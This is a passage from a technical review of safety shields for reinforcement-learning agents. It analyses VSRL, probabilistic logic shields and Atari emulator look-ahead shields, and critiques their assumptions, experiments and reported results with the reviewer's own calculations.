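The repair works only if the agent may always brake fully, even when no action passes the rule. For example, after the permitted acceleration from a true gap of 7.5 meters, the agent is moving at 4.5 meters per second with 5.375 meters left and needs 5.06 to stop. Suppose the detector now returns 5.4, which is almost exactly right. Subtracting ε leaves 4.9, so even full braking fails the rule, though it would stop the agent in time. VSRL would then have no action to choose from. Assumption 2 excludes such states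 by definition, but detection errors that assumption 1 permits can produce them. The stop-sign model of Fulton and colleagues avoids this problem because it always permits full braking.

The two versions of the paper differ most in how they describe assumption 1. In 2020, Hunt and colleagues called all four assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". In 2021, they removed that sentence and called assumption 1 strong, because no method exists for verifying that an object detector's errors stay within a bound, and no compelling evidence shows that bounded errors cover all the ways in which detectors fail.

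The second reason is the more serious one, I think it is fair to say, for a shield of this design.

No value of ε covers an object that the detector misses altogether, because ε only accounts for errors in position. VSRL's detection rule can cause such misses in at least two ways. If the network gives a hazard a probability of 0.49, the rule leaves it off the list and the shield lets the agent drive straight at it. If two hazards of the same type have their centers in neighboring cells, the rule keeps only the one with the higher probability. Fulton and colleagues had suggested requirements that would address the first case, such as object permanence, which means that something on the road should not vanish from one image to the next. They add that tools for verifying such requirements do not yet exist.

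VSRL also leaves out a safeguard of its predecessor. Fulton and Platzer's agent checks at every step whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. If it doesn't, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to situations that the model covers. VSRL checks only the actions, so it doesn't detect when assumption 3 fails during a run.

### Replacing a rejected action at random

During training, the agent picks an action based on the image. The detector extracts the positions, and the shield checks the action against the formula. If the action fails, the shield draws a replacement uniformly at random from the actions that pass.

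VSRL treats the shield as part of the environment, which settles what reward a rejected action gets. When the agent chooses an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a randomly drawn safe one, and the agent receives that action's reward. If there are two safe actions, worth 4 and 0 in the long run, choosing an unsafe action is worth 2.

An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so an unsafe action is never better than the best safe one. From this, Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy in the modified environment is also the best among all safe policies in the original one. The learning algorithm is unchanged, so any general convergence results for it still hold. They point out that if the replacement were instead chosen according to the agent's own preferences among the safe actions, the executed actions would no longer follow the distribution that the agent learned, which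 may interfere with training.

"Safe" in this theorem means "passes the check", so a wide margin reduces reward. With ε = 1 in the braking example, the agent may not accelerate at a detected gap of 8, even if the reading is perfect. The theorem is also about which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that a given algorithm will find it. An agent can end up choosing unsafe actions wherever the lottery is as good as any safe action, so this shield, too, must stay in place after training.

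### Four environments

Hunt and colleagues compared PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm) with and without the shield in four small environments.

In XO, the agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for every X it collects and losing one for every O. The detector tracks the agent and the Os but not the Xs.

In adaptive cruise control, a car has to follow another at a set distance without hitting it or falling too far behind.

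In goal-finding, the agent steers around red circles to reach a green one, and touching a red circle ends the episode.

The fourth environment, pointmesses, gives the agent an incentive to break the rules. The agent earns rewards for cleaning up messes, which are marked with blue crosses. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes takes its place, so the agent can earn more rewards by causing collisions.

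The table gives the results of the 2020 version. The counts of unsafe actions cover all of training, and every figure is the median of at least four runs.

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal-finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
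| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The 2021 version changes only the XO results. PPO now takes 14,108 unsafe actions and earns a reward of 10, while VSRL takes 0 and earns 14.5.

A median of zero could hide a bad run, but Hunt and colleagues also write that VSRL explored every environment without reaching any unsafe state. They do not say whether the count uses true or detected positions. If it uses detected positions, VSRL would score zero by construction, because it never executes an action that fails its own check.

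The shield clearly helped in cruise control, where the reward nearly doubled. The safest driving there also earns the most reward, so blocking collisions guides the agent toward good driving. In goal-finding, the two agents earned practically equal rewards, and both struggled with the task. Both also struggled in pointmesses, which weakens that experiment as a test of whether an agent will accept collisions to earn more reward. Unshielded PPO hit thousands of obstacles but ended with slightly less reward than VSRL, so the results give no evidence that it gained reward by colliding.

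### What zero violations can rule out

The difference between thousands of unsafe actions and none can't be due to chance. It is harder to estimate how rare violations would be in longer use, and the estimate depends on how many steps the agents trained for.

The appendix gives most of the settings for PPO. Training ran 32 copies of the environment in parallel and updated the policy after 64 steps in each, or 2,048 steps in total. Neither version states the number of updates. An agent takes one action per step, so a cruise control run with 13,983 unsafe actions lasted at least 13,983 steps, and probably far more.

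If each step has the same independent probability p of a violation, the chance of N steps without one is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so N clean steps rule out, with 95% confidence, any violation rate above about 3/N. The table applies this bound to an agent that makes ten decisions a second. That rate is invented, and all the figures were calculated for this report.

| Clean steps (N) | Highest rate not ruled out | One violation every |
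|---|---|---|
| 13,983 | 1 in 4,700 steps | 8 minutes |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 steps | 9 hours |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million steps | 4 days |

Even the last row would be a poor result for a car. The steps of a training run are also not independent. Neighboring images look alike, so a detector that misreads one will probably misread the next, and the policy changes throughout training. The most cautious approach is to count whole runs instead of steps. After four runs without a violation, the probability that another run would contain one could still be as high as 53%.

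We also can't infer much about ε from the clean record. An error of one meter does no harm when the obstacle is 20 meters away, so a detector could often exceed its bound without causing a collision. Hunt and colleagues do not report a measured detector error in either version. They tested the detector on 5,000 freshly generated images during its training, but only to decide when to lower the learning rate and which saved network to keep. They had the true positions for these images, so they could have measured the error directly.

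### Plain images

Object detection is about as easy as it gets in these environments, because each object is a small flat symbol that is always the same size and on the same background. The released code keeps the images used to render the environments in the same folder as the detector's configuration files, so the detector seems to have been trained on the same symbols it later had to find.

One picture per object is enough under these conditions, but it wouldn't be for pedestrians, who differ from each other and change shape as they walk. IBM acknowledges in its documentation that more visually complex settings, such as the real world, would need a good pre-trained detector.

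In the 2021 version, Hunt and colleagues argue that the approach can scale, because CenterNet works on real photographs and processes between 52 and 142 images a second. That is fast enough for an Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second. This speed shows that a larger detector could run in time, but not that its errors would stay within a bound. Hunt and colleagues name adversarial robustness, or resistance to images manipulated to fool a network, as the next thing to work on.

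Atari lies somewhere in between. Its sprites come from a small fixed set, which suits both template matching and training on images made by pasting in sprites, but they flicker, overlap and change shape as they move.

Research on proved shields has continued, for example in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which cites KeYmaera X and the work of Fulton and Platzer. Some researchers have since used VSRL as a baseline in experiments with noisy detections, and others have measured a camera's error rate instead of assuming a bound on its error.

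## Shields that weigh uncertain detections

VSRL turns every detection into a yes or a no, so its shield treats a hazard given a probability of 0.49 the same as one given 0.01. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) instead feeds these probabilities into a small logic program that computes how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them.

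### From a detection to a probability of safety

The program is written in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can carry probabilities. It contains the policy's current action probabilities, the sensor readings and a few safety rules. In the paper's driving example, the sensor gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle in front, and under one of the rules, accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

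When several facts matter, ProbLog goes through every combination of true and false facts, multiplies the probabilities within each one, and adds the products for those in which the rules make the action safe. The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. To avoid repeating this work, ProbLog compiles the rules once into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Each later evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

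The multiplication assumes that the facts are independent, but detections often aren't. Suppose a detector detects one ghost that could be in either of two cells, and gives each cell a probability of 0.5. If an action is fatal in both cases, the program still calculates a 25% chance that both cells are empty and rates the action as 25% safe. ProbLog can express mutually exclusive alternatives, but the Pac-Man program in the paper lists the cells as separate facts.

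### Reweighting the policy

Let π(a) be the probability with which the policy plays action a, and p(a) the program's probability that a is safe. The shielded policy multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a) = p(a) π(a) / Σ_b p(b) π(b)

In the following invented example, the only danger is a fire in the next cell.

| Action | Policy | Fire there | Safe | Product | Shielded policy |
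|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Left | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.47, the probability that the original policy picks a safe action. The shielded policy raises this to about 0.67, but the agent still moves ahead about a fifth of the time, although the program gives that action an 80% chance of being unsafe. A hard shield that blocks every action with a fire reading of 0.5 or more would leave only "left", which is safe with probability 0.9. Rounding the readings is therefore safer in this example, even by the detector's own probabilities.

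The shield can have little effect when the policy strongly prefers one action. If the policy chooses "ahead" 99% of the time and "left" 1%, the shielded agent still goes ahead 96% of the time. Even if "ahead" had a 99% chance of being unsafe, the agent would choose it 52% of the time. The shield rules out an action only if its probability of being safe is exactly zero. The sensor networks in the experiments end in a sigmoid function, which approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them.

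### The safety term in training

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Yang and colleagues compute this update for the shielded policy π⁺, because the executed action comes from π⁺. They can do so because the circuit is differentiable, so the gradient passes back through the shield into the policy network. Many hard shields instead pick the action from the filtered policy and then update the unfiltered one, as if the action had come from it. That mismatch can leave the agent with a poor policy.

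Reward can still teach the agent bad habits, because some unsafe actions get through and a few of those pay off. The training objective therefore includes a safety loss,

−log P(safe under π⁺),

multiplied by a weight w (the source writes α). The loss is zero when the shielded policy is certainly safe, and about 0.41 in the example above. It covers every available action and not just the executed one, so the agent can learn that "ahead" is dangerous without going there.

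### Safer than before, by the program's own numbers

Yang and colleagues prove that in every state the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one. The original policy's safety is the average of p, and the shielded policy's is the average of p² divided by the average of p. The shielded policy's safety is never lower, because the average of a square is never below the square of the average. The improvement equals the policy-weighted variance of p across the actions, divided by the average of p. In the example, that is 0.092 / 0.47 ≈ 0.20.

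If all actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing. The theorem also sets no minimum level of safety. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state that this kind of shield guarantees only that the policy is safer in expectation than the unshielded one, not that each step is safe.

A second theorem promises convergence to an optimal policy, but only with perfect safety information in every state.

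Both results assume that the program's probabilities are correct. A detector is calibrated if, for example, the hazard is present in 80% of the cases it rates at 0.8. For an uncalibrated detector, let q(a) be the true probability that action a is safe. The same algebra (done for this report) shows that the true improvement is the covariance of p and q across the actions, divided by the average of p. The shield therefore still helps if its probabilities are too high or too low, as long as it tends to rate safer actions higher.

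If the program ranks the actions' safety in the wrong order, the shield makes the policy less safe. For example, a policy might play two actions equally often, and the program might rate them 0.9 and 0.3 safe when the true values are 0.1 and 0.9. Shielding would then raise the policy's safety from 0.60 to 0.75 according to the program's ratings, but its true safety would fall from 0.50 to 0.30.

Whether a soft shield beats a hard one also depends on miscalibration. The next table, also calculated for this report, uses the earlier policy that goes ahead half the time. It assumes that a fire is certainly ahead and that the other cells are correctly rated as free.

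| Detector's reading for the fire | Soft shield: enters the fire | Hard shield with a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% |

The soft shield is better only when the detector rates a real danger below the cutoff but well above zero. Neither shield can do anything about a confident miss. (The hard shield pays for its advantage in false alarms, since it blocks a free cell just as firmly when the reading is 0.6.)

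The confidence ranges of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues account for errors in estimating how the environment changes, but not for errors in reading an image. They also need plenty of data. In one Pac-Man game, the ranges from very few samples were so wide that no shield could be built.

### Fires, ghosts and grass

Yang and colleagues tested their shield in three environments, in which the agent's network receives a reduced grayscale image.

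In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid with stationary fires. In Pac-Man, the fires move like ghosts. Touching a fire in either environment is a violation and ends the episode. In Car Racing, the agent has to complete a lap, and driving onto the grass is a violation. Each environment also has a harder configuration, with unreliable actions in Stars, a second ghost in Pac-Man and a track with more curves in Car Racing.

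The "perfect" sensors output the truth as 0 or 1. The "noisy" sensors are small convolutional networks, trained beforehand on 3,000 random images for Stars and Pac-Man and 2,000 for Car Racing, then frozen. Their accuracy was above 99% on 100 validation images, but even a perfect score on so few images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of 3% of images. A sensor with high accuracy can also miss a larger share of fires, because most cells are not on fire. In the training images for Stars and Pac-Man, 30 of the 225 cells (about 13%) are on fire, so a sensor that got 1% of its readings wrong, all of them misses, would overlook about one fire in 13 (calculated here). The paper does not report calibration.

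The safety rules for Stars check the four neighboring cells. For Car Racing, the inputs are readings for grass in front, on the left and on the right. If only one side has grass, turning toward it or accelerating is unsafe. The printed rules never use the front reading, don't account for speed, and treat every action as safe if there is grass on both sides.

Yang and colleagues compared the soft shield with plain PPO and with a hard shield they call VSRL. The hard shield uses the same rules and sensors as the soft one but rounds the readings to 0 or 1. It lacks the proved formula of the original VSRL. It also replaces a rejected action by redrawing from the policy until an action passes, which Hunt and colleagues had warned could interfere with training. The results below are therefore weak evidence about the original VSRL.

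Every agent trained for 600,000 steps, with five runs per setting. The table gives violations counted from the first training step, with the return in brackets. Both are rescaled, and the scale for violations differs between configurations.

| Environment | No shield | Hard, perfect sensors | Soft, perfect sensors | Hard, noisy sensors | Soft, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 (0.68) | 0.00 (0.57) | 0.00 (0.71) | 0.00 (0.61) | 0.01 (0.74) |
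| Stars 2 | 0.89 (0.50) | 0.58 (0.43) | 0.42 (0.44) | 0.59 (0.43) | 0.35 (0.46) |
| Pac-Man 1 | 0.92 (0.74) | 0.74 (0.72) | 0.65 (0.85) | 0.72 (0.71) | 0.65 (0.71) |
| Pac-Man 2 | 0.82 (0.56) | 0.62 (0.56) | 0.58 (0.59) | 0.67 (0.46) | 0.59 (0.62) |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 (0.77) | 0.84 (0.74) | 0.21 (0.62) | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.18 (0.83) |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 (0.58) | 0.67 (0.55) | 0.17 (0.65) | 0.51 (0.67) | 0.17 (0.74) |
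| Average (calculated) | 0.78 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.60) | 0.34 (0.64) | 0.55 (0.62) | 0.33 (0.68) |

On average, the soft shield has the fewest violations and doesn't reduce return, but violations are still frequent. The violation scale for Pac-Man 1 runs to 7,000, so ghosts caught the soft-shielded agent about 4,550 times, or once every 130 steps, compared with about 6,400 times without a shield.

### Sensor noise does not explain the gap

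Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding the readings harms safety, but their table doesn't support this. The hard shield did no worse with noisy sensors (0.55) than with perfect ones (0.58), and the soft shield's lead is about the same in both cases. With perfect sensors, every probability is already 0 or 1, so rounding changes nothing and the two shields turn a given policy into the same filtered policy. The soft shield's lead in that case has to come from training.

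Stars 1 tests the shields most directly, because its rules describe the danger completely. The hard shield had no recorded violations, even with noisy sensors. The soft shield had about 150, on a scale that runs to 15,000. Without the safety loss, it had about 4,350, because it still allowed some of the actions it rated as dangerous. In this environment, the safety loss prevented most of the violations that the hard shield prevented by blocking actions.

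The effect of the safety loss in Car Racing is harder to explain. With perfect sensors, the shielded policy is certain to be safe under the program's rules, so the loss should be zero. The paper notes that the method then reduces to the shielded gradient alone. Yet adding the loss cut violations from 0.58 to 0.21 on the smoother track and from 0.32 to 0.17 on the curlier one. Either five runs are too few for a reliable comparison, or the experiment code differs from the printed formula.

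The paper attributes the hard shield's poor driving to inertia, which the grass sensors don't measure, and suggests that an agent has to act a little unsafely to learn about it. This is consistent with the results for a variant of the hard shield that accepts any action with a set probability. With noisy sensors, the variant did best on both tracks when that probability was 0.5. But inertia doesn't explain why the soft shield did so well with perfect sensors, since that shield also never plays an action that is unsafe under the rules.

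Yang and colleagues chose the weight w separately for each configuration, by the lowest number of violations. This could have made their method look better than it is, but it had little effect. With noisy sensors, violations average 0.35 to 0.37 (calculated from their results) when any one of the weights they tried from 0.1 to 1 is used for all configurations. A weight of 5 raises the average to 0.60 and cuts the return by more than half.

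### One to three steps ahead

The Stars and Car Racing programs look one step ahead. The Pac-Man program looks two steps ahead, using 12 sensors for the cells up to two moves away. It assumes that the agent acts once and then stands still, and that a ghost can go to any neighboring cell.

Under these assumptions, a ghost next to the agent can reach every cell that the agent could move to within two moves. All actions then get the same probability of being safe, so the reweighting has no effect when the danger is greatest. (With a perfect sensor, that probability is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.) The longer horizon still helps because it steers the agent away before the ghost gets that close.

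| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

If each listed time is for one decision, 600,000 training steps with a four-step horizon would take about 190 days, which may be why that row has no result. On 2023 hardware, even the two-step program would have been slightly too slow for an Atari agent, which has 67 milliseconds per decision.

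### Longer horizons and learned symbols

Later work from the same university avoids the growing circuit by learning long-term safety from experience. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose among options, short routines such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The safety of an option is the product of the safety of its steps, averaged over the ways it can unfold. Three steps that are each 90% safe make an option about 73% safe. A neural network learns to estimate an option's safety from the one-step probabilities, and the shield reweights options the way the earlier shield reweighted single actions.

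They tested the new shield on a city map where the car repeats its previous action with probability 0.3, much like sticky actions in Atari. Compared with the one-step shield, it reduced violations by 98% when the network had learned its estimates beforehand, and by 75% when the network learned them during training. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach its goal. The estimates carry no guarantee, though, and the experiments assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the method has not been tested on camera images.

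Another drawback of the 2023 approach is that someone has to label the fires in images before the sensors can learn. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train their detector only on whether a move broke the rules. Their main image task is Sudoku with handwritten digits. The detector's structure gives zero probability to impossible boards, such as one with two digits in the same cell, so it doesn't treat detections as independent. The shield then takes the single most likely board and blocks every move that is illegal on it.

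Han and colleagues measure the share of training episodes with at least one violation. On the largest Sudoku board, five by five, the share was 2.5% for their hard mask and 53.7% for the method of Yang and colleagues, while plain PPO broke the rules in every episode. On the smallest board, the shares for the first two methods were 6.1% and 16.1%. The two methods differ in how they read the image as well as in how they use the reading, so the gap can't be attributed to hard blocking alone. The detector also learns from broken rules, which do no harm in Sudoku.

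## Atari agents shielded by running the emulator ahead

Most of the shields covered so far needed someone to describe how the environment works, as a model, a formula or a set of logical rules. For an Atari game, the emulator is already an exact description, and its save function lets a shield try out an action before the agent commits to it. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues built a shield this way in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021). They also used the technique to audit agents that others had already trained, to find out how much needed fixing.

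### Writing 43 safety properties

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties by hand for a set of Atari games, which they count as 31 in the introduction and 30 later. Many of the properties forbid losing a life. Others are specific to one game, such as not letting the weapon overheat in Assault or not stepping out of bounds in the basketball game Double Dunk. The researchers call their choice of properties highly subjective.

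Each property needs a labelling function. Giacobbe and colleagues found it hard to work out what each byte in the console's memory represents, even for simple properties, so their functions use three other sources.

In many games, the emulator reports the number of lives left, so a drop in that number marks a lost life. The score is enough to check some other properties. In Boxing, an opponent wins by knockout after landing 100 hits, and the agent loses points only when it is hit, so the function adds up the lost points until they reach 100.

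When neither number is enough to check a property, the function has to use the screen image, either by checking for certain colors in certain places or by tracking objects across the screen. In Assault, for example, the player loses a life by overheating or by being hit by an enemy's shot, so the life counter doesn't show which one happened. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, these image-based functions took by far the most work and are the most likely to contain mistakes.

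Two labels describe how hard a property is. A property is *shallow* if, before every violation, the agent could still have stayed safe at some point in the last 10 frames (a sixth of a second). Assault:overheat is shallow because the agent can keep its weapon from overheating just by holding its fire, even one frame beforehand.

A property is *minimal* if an agent has to satisfy it to reach 10% of a human's score. Bowling:no-hit, which forbids missing all the pins, is minimal because a player who keeps missing scores next to nothing. But it isn't shallow, because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the miss itself.

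### The audit

Giacobbe and colleagues considered 29 learning algorithms and kept the most successful ones for which trained agents were available: Ape-X, A3C, IQN and Rainbow. They added the older DQN for comparison. Some algorithms came in more than one implementation, which made seven agents. (The extended abstract of *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, published at a conference the same year, has six agents and 42 properties, and the documentation of the code, *bounded-prescience*, mentions nine agents.)

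Each run began with a different number of idle steps, which gave 30 starting states. Both the games and the agents are deterministic, so a single run from each starting state covers everything that can happen from there. An agent satisfies a property if none of its 30 runs contains an unsafe state.

This makes the audit a proof by enumeration, with no sampling error. The proof covers only these 30 starting states and games of up to five minutes. It also depends on the emulator's random seed, because the emulator fills its memory with random values when it starts.

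Checking seven agents against 43 properties takes 301 analyses, or 9,030 games (calculated here). The agent satisfied the property in 72 of these analyses. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and all seven satisfied four, three of which were minimal. In Assault, every agent let the weapon overheat, which a beginner could avoid by watching the heat bar.

Agents that scored higher also tended to have more safe runs, with a correlation of 0.69. But even the safest agent, IQN, was safe in fewer than 50% of its runs.

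In most analyses, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. Giacobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the properties are robust, since small variations at the start rarely change the result. They write in their conclusion that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, but this is inconsistent with their own numbers.

The analysis counts a whole game as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. For a property such as "never lose a life", a game in which the agent dies once counts the same as one in which it dies five times, which matters when judging the shield.

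### Trying out actions in a copy of the game

The shield works on a finished agent, without any further training. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It lets the agent play H steps ahead in the emulator. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent's action goes through.
2. If something unsafe does happen, it rolls the emulator back and tries other actions, starting with those that the agent rates highest.
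3. It executes the first action it finds that begins a path of H safe steps.
4. If no action begins such a path, it executes the agent's original choice.

The agents in the study rate every available action, so the shield always has an order of preference to follow. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road full of cars, the shield normally allows both "up" and "down", but it blocks "up" if a car is about to pass just ahead.

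### One safe path or all of them

Giacobbe and colleagues describe a safe action in two incompatible ways. In the introduction and the extended abstract, they write that the shield picks an action whose traces are all safe, but their formal definition requires only one safe path that begins with the action.

The introduction's wording and the formal definition lead to very different shields. Suppose the heat bar in Assault is nearly full and one more shot would overheat the weapon. Under the introduction's wording, the shield would have to block "left", because the agent could fire on the next step and so not every path that begins with "left" is safe. It would have to block every other action for the same reason. Under the formal definition, it blocks only "fire", because the agent can move left and then keep from firing.

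In the safety games of the first shields, an action had to be safe against every move of the environment, but the agent needed only one safe way to continue. A deterministic game responds to each action in one way, so the search branches only on the agent's choices. Requiring all branches to be safe would treat the agent's later choices as if an opponent made them. The formal definition is clearly the sensible one, and the conference poster for the same paper also describes the shield as changing an action that *unavoidably* leads to an unsafe state within the horizon.

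Under this definition, the states that have a safe path of H steps are exactly those left after H rounds of the procedure that computes the winning region. (This follows from the two definitions; the paper doesn't discuss it.) The emulator search carries out those rounds only for the agent's current state, so it never has to list other states.

The shield blocks an action only if every path that begins with it leads to a violation within H steps. The emulator search can still let a fatal action through if the consequences lie beyond that horizon. Shields built on a conservative abstraction never let a fatal action through, but they sometimes block harmless ones.

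Giacobbe and colleagues call a policy *bounded safe* if it picks an action that begins a safe path whenever one exists. When none exists, any action satisfies the definition, so an agent can be bounded safe at every step and still reach a dead end and violate the property there. The fallback in a dead end is to hand control back to the original policy. This doesn't cause the violation, which is already certain, but it may bring it forward by a few steps.

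### The cost of the search

With n actions to choose from at each step, there are nᴴ paths of H steps. An Atari joystick allows up to 18 actions.

| Steps ahead (H) | Paths with 18 actions | Paths with 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,889,568 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | 1 million |

Many of these paths share their first steps, so a complete search at H = 5 takes about 2 million emulator steps. A single decision would take 22 minutes (calculated here) with a frame skip of four and an emulator running at a hundred times real time, the speed Bellemare and colleagues gave in 2012.

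The overhead is usually far lower because the program starts from the assumption that the agent is about to play safely. As long as this holds, the only extra work is checking frames that the game would have produced anyway. Giacobbe and colleagues call the overhead in this case minimal. When the agent does run into a violation, a safe alternative is often easy to find. If it has just overheated its weapon, for example, replacing the last shot with almost any other action will do. The program also stores unsafe paths from one step to the next, so it doesn't search them again.

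The search is longest in states that have no safe path, because the program must try every path to establish this. The shield also can't help in these states. In Bowling, when the ball is five steps away from missing the pins, the program may search almost 2 million paths and then take the action the agent had already chosen.

A longer horizon does not solve the problem, because there are too many paths to consider. If the throw happened 200 frames earlier, which is 50 decisions at a frame skip of four, there are about 6 × 10⁶² paths.

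### The results at five steps

Giacobbe and colleagues report detailed results for two agents, DQN and IQN, with H = 5 and the same 30 starting states. With the shield, both agents satisfied every shallow property in all 30 games. The poster says the same of all the agents in the conference version.

This part of the result is solid, and it is possible to say why. Suppose an agent takes an action after which it can no longer stay safe. If the property is shallow, the violation follows within 10 frames, whatever the agent does. A search that covers at least 10 frames will find that every continuation fails, so it will block the action. For shallow properties, then, a short look-ahead gives the same protection as the complete winning region, with no time limit, provided the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe. (The argument isn't in the paper, but it needs only the paper's definition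 of "shallow".)

Giacobbe and colleagues write in the introduction that a bound of three steps was enough to fix the simple properties. If each search step is one decision at a frame skip of four, three steps cover 12 frames, which would explain this result.

The result is less surprising given that "shallow" roughly means "fixable by a short search". Success on these properties mainly confirms that the program works and that the properties were sorted correctly. The poster lists four shallow properties: Assault:overheat, DoubleDunk:out-of-bounds, Gravitar:fuel and Seaquest:early-surface. The code documentation also counts a second Double Dunk rule as shallow, which forbids shooting before clearing the ball, but the poster groups that rule with the other properties.

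The shield had mixed results on the remaining properties, where its effect was harder to predict. It fixed violations of some difficult properties that the agents had already satisfied in most of their games. This makes sense because an agent that usually avoids dead ends needs help only with an occasional late mistake.

DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every game, both with and without the shield. IQN did the same for 21. In the conference version, the shield reduced the number of properties that no agent satisfied only from 24 to 22.

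The share of safe games may understate progress on these properties. If a shield cut an agent's deaths from five per game to one, that share would stay at 0%. Most Atari games go on until the player runs out of lives, so five minutes without a death is a demanding standard. Giacobbe and colleagues report only the share of safe games, not the number of violations per game, which would have shown whether the shield helped.

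The paper concludes that the shield improves the safety of all agents across all games, but by its own measure DQN shows no improvement on 60% of the properties. The experiment establishes the narrower claim that five steps of exact look-ahead remove the violations that an agent could still have prevented a moment earlier.

The shielded agents scored only slightly more points than before. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that training hadn't prevented the violations because avoiding them adds few points, which seems a good explanation. If an overheated weapon loses the agent one life out of several, training for points gives it little incentive to keep the heat bar low.

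### Dead ends beyond the horizon

The emulator satisfies two of the three premises behind a shield's guarantee. The model covers the real dynamics because it is the game itself, and the current state is correct because the program copies it. Hunt and colleagues had to assume both. The drawback is that this method doesn't address shielding from images, because the shield has access to the game's actual future while the agent plays from the screen.

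The copy of the emulator also reproduces events that look random to a player. If the game is about to place a new enemy in the agent's path, the copy will place it there too. A shield that works from the screen would have to allow for every place the enemy might appear, and so for many possible outcomes of each action.

Even with a perfect copy of the emulator, the shield can only prevent violations that are still avoidable when they come within its search horizon. In Seaquest, surfacing too early is a shallow violation, which a short search can prevent because the submarine can turn back just below the surface. Running out of oxygen can become unavoidable much earlier. Suppose the submarine needs 40 decisions to reach the surface and has oxygen for 39. A five-step search detects no problem until five steps of oxygen remain, and by then the submarine has been doomed for 34 steps.

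Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this difficulty with oxygen because their model of Seaquest was small enough for a program to compute the winning region. But someone has to write such a model, which is much harder for a game with many moving enemies, such as Assault.

The shield also deals with one property at a time. When it guards against overheating, it accepts a path on which an enemy destroys the agent. The formal definition counts the end of the game as a safe state, so a path on which the agent loses its last life in some other way is still considered safe. A designer could combine several properties into one labelling function, but there would then be fewer safe paths to find.

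### When the buttons stick

The search assumes that the emulator will carry out the actions the shield has planned. With sticky actions, this is no longer true.

In the earlier example of the nearly full heat bar, suppose the agent fired on its last step. The search finds that releasing the button is safe, so the shield releases it. But one time in four, the emulator holds the button down for another frame. If that frame produces a shot, the weapon overheats even though the search was correct and the shield worked as intended.

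Giacobbe and colleagues describe sticky actions and random frame skips, but they vary only the number of idle steps at the start of the game. Their results therefore don't carry over to the settings the Farama Foundation now recommends.

The search could also cover the other outcomes, but this would take more computation. Sticky actions with a frame skip of four give each decision five possible outcomes. Gym, which many researchers used to run Atari games at the time, can instead repeat each action for a random number of frames drawn from a fixed range. Giacobbe and colleagues give three equally likely values for this number.

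| Source of chance | Branches per decision | Branches over five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1.9 million |
| Random frame skip, 3 values | 54 | 459 million |
| Sticky actions, frame skip of 4 | 90 | 5.9 billion |

(These figures were calculated from the number of outcomes.) The shield would also need a new rule for handling the branches. If it requires every branch to be safe, it will block many actions, as in the corridor with sticky actions. If it allows a small risk, it becomes a probabilistic shield and has to calculate each branch's probability.

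If someone repeats the experiment with a saved copy of the game that includes the random number generator's state, the look-ahead will also predict when sticky actions repeat the previous input. The shield would then score very well under sticky actions even if it could not handle chance at all.

If the game involved real chance, the 30 runs would also be only a sample of the possible games rather than all of them. Even if none of the 30 had a violation, up to 9.5% of games could have one, at 95% confidence (calculated here).

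### Labels that nobody has proved

Running the emulator ahead does not show that the labels are correct. Giacobbe and colleagues report no error rate for their labelling functions, so "exact" describes the search, not the labels that define what it looks for.

Mistakes in the labels are hard to notice because the same function guides the shield and scores the result. For example, if the function returns "safe" when an explosion briefly covers the heat bar, the shield could let the weapon overheat at that moment, and the evaluation would still record a safe game.

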